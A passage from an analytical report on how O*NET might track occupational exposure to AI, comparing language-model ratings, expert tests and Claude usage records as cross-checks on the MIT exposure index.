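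AI companies have the usage records and could update estimates more often than anyone else, but they have a commercial interest in how useful their products appear, and they can change what they record whenever a product changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is independent and has an audience, but it built its first categories from other people's scores.

The O\*NET programme may be the best home for a long-running series of estimates, because it already maintains the task list and keeps old versions. In their June 2026 review of research on AI and work, written for the programme, Putka and colleagues recommended that O\*NET consider 16 AI indices of its own. Four concern the knowledge and skills a job requires. The other twelve form six pairs, each with one index for whether AI can automate the work and one for whether it can help a person do it. Some cover single tasks, while others use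 a model to rate an occupation as a whole, because adding up separate tasks can miss how they depend on one another.

Several language models would produce the ratings, each running the same prompt more than once. Differences between the models, and between runs of one model, would show how uncertain a rating is. The programme would repeat the ratings whenever an occupation's description changes, and also at regular intervals because AI keeps improving. Any replacement model would have to rate at least as well as the old one. Users could see how an occupation's scores had changed from quarter to quarter. The review also advises against depending on outside data that nobody has promised to maintain, which would rule out building the indices on one company's usage records.

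This is close to the procedure above, but it has two gaps. First, a replacement model can be as good as the old one and still give higher scores. Unless the programme also links the releases, the quarterly charts could then show the change of rater as AI progress. Second, the description of the assumed AI system could be vague. The review suggests that the prompt might refer to a white paper on the current state of AI, written by a language model. Saving that paper with each release would at least document the baseline, but a mistake in it would affect every rating.

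Indices of behaviour outside the formal task list, such as volunteering to mentor junior staff, would be especially hard to compare over time. O\*NET has no list of such behaviour, so language models would first have to write one, and rewrite it whenever an occupation changed significantly. A new score could then reflect the new list as much as better AI. All of this is still a proposal and, according to the review, would take a meaningful investment.

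### Checking ratings, tests and usage against one another

Ratings are the only practical way to cover every task, because testing them all would take far too much expert time. If every O\*NET task took experts as long to do and review as GDPval's tasks, about eight and a half hours each, testing one model on all of them would require about 160,000 hours of expert work, or roughly 90 working years. Testing a model on the set of 200 tasks would take about 1,700 hours the first time, but only about 360 hours for a new model, because the experts' own work can be reused.

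| Method | Cost of covering all O\*NET tasks once | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by seven models | About 132,000 model outputs | Mistakes that all the raters share; progress that nobody has written about |
| Tests on real work | About 160,000 expert hours, if it were possible | Physical work and most work with other people |
| Usage records | Low for a company that already keeps them | Other companies' products; people who don't use AI; tasks where rules or habits prevent its use |

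Human raters have gaps in their knowledge too. Putka and colleagues point out that someone who knows a job well may know little about AI, and vice versa.

Usage records can show where ratings may be too low. The MIT researchers had enough recorded Claude use to count for 1,288 tasks, and their grounded index, with all models weighted equally, put 159 of these (12%) in the E0 range. For statistical assistants, all seven models rated interviewing people and keeping track of their responses as E0, although people had used Claude for it. The label may still be right, since Claude may have helped without halving the time, but the recorded use is a good reason to test the task.

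Usage also gives some support to the labels that changed. The table covers tasks that GPT-4 labelled E1 in 2023.

| New label in the MIT index | Share of tasks with recorded Claude use |
|---|---|
| Still E1 | 29.6% |
| Lowered to E2 or E3 | 16.2% |
| Lowered to E0 | 8.6% |

People used Claude least for the tasks that the new index lowered most, as one would expect if the changes were right. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the labels come from the version of the index that the researchers had adjusted to Claude use. Using the unadjusted version would be a fairer check.

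Ratings can also reveal gaps in usage records. If raters consider a task fully exposed but nobody has used Claude for it, researchers could survey workers to find out why. Tests can settle some of the remaining disagreements between ratings and usage. Researchers should also test a random sample of tasks on which the two agree, to find mistakes that both contain.

These checks work only if the methods stay separate. The MIT index moved 170 tasks out of E0, and these are the clearest candidates for work that AI has become able to do since 2023. The researchers could not check any of them against Anthropic's measure, because its 2023 filter sets the score of every such task to zero. Checking them would require unfiltered usage counts or direct tests of the tasks.
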